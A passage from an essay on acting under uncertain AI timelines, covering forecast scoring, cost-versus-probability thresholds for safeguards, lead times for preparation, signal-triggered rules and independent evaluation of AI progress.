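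Scoring forecasts will not help much either. Nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction, so in any surviving record the people who warned of it will look wrong. A warning may also prevent the disaster it predicts. If companies slow down and nothing terrible happens, we will not know whether the danger was real. None of this makes the probability low, and Rabi's answer to Fermi still applies, that a ten percent chance is not remote if it means we may die.

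### Acting on wide dates

In August Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would take over programming by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A government that planned only for 2030 would be unprepared if this happened by June 2027 or after October 2070, each of which has a one-in-ten chance under his forecast.

Even a wide range of forecast dates can settle a decision. A precaution is worth its cost if the probability that it will be needed is higher than the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion if transformative AI arrives by 2036. It is worth buying if the probability of arrival by then is above 5%. Davidson's 8% and Cotra's 35% are both above that threshold, so two people who used those figures could disagree about dates and still agree to buy the safeguard. Only someone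 who put the probability below 5% would refuse, so the debate should focus on whether it is that low.

Lead times matter more than median forecasts of when a technology will arrive. Mosca's rule for encryption is to add the years that data must stay secret to the years it will take to replace the old system. If the total is longer than the wait for a code-breaking quantum computer, it is already too late. Similarly, if a country needs four years to train AI inspectors and there is a 30% chance of transformative AI within four years, then starting today still leaves a 30% chance that the inspectors won't be ready in time. Measures that take longest to prepare should therefore start first, even if they seem less urgent.

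Other measures can wait for a signal. A government could decide now that stricter rules will apply once independent testers find that AI agents can finish week-long research projects without help. This saves money if progress stalls, but it works only if there is enough time between the signal and the arrival of transformative AI. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that gap may be less than a year.

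The failed forecasts are a reason to avoid commitments that would be ruinous if the predicted date were wrong. A health ministry that believed Amodei's forecast about disease might train fewer oncologists. If he is wrong, it would take more than a decade to make up the shortage. Training too many would do only modest harm if he is right.

Decision makers could also pay forecasters to publish separate probabilities for funding, permission and technical success every few months, so that others can see which has changed. OpenAI says governments should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Such a rule would be much more useful if outside testers could publish the evidence behind their conclusions, which METR mostly could not do in November.
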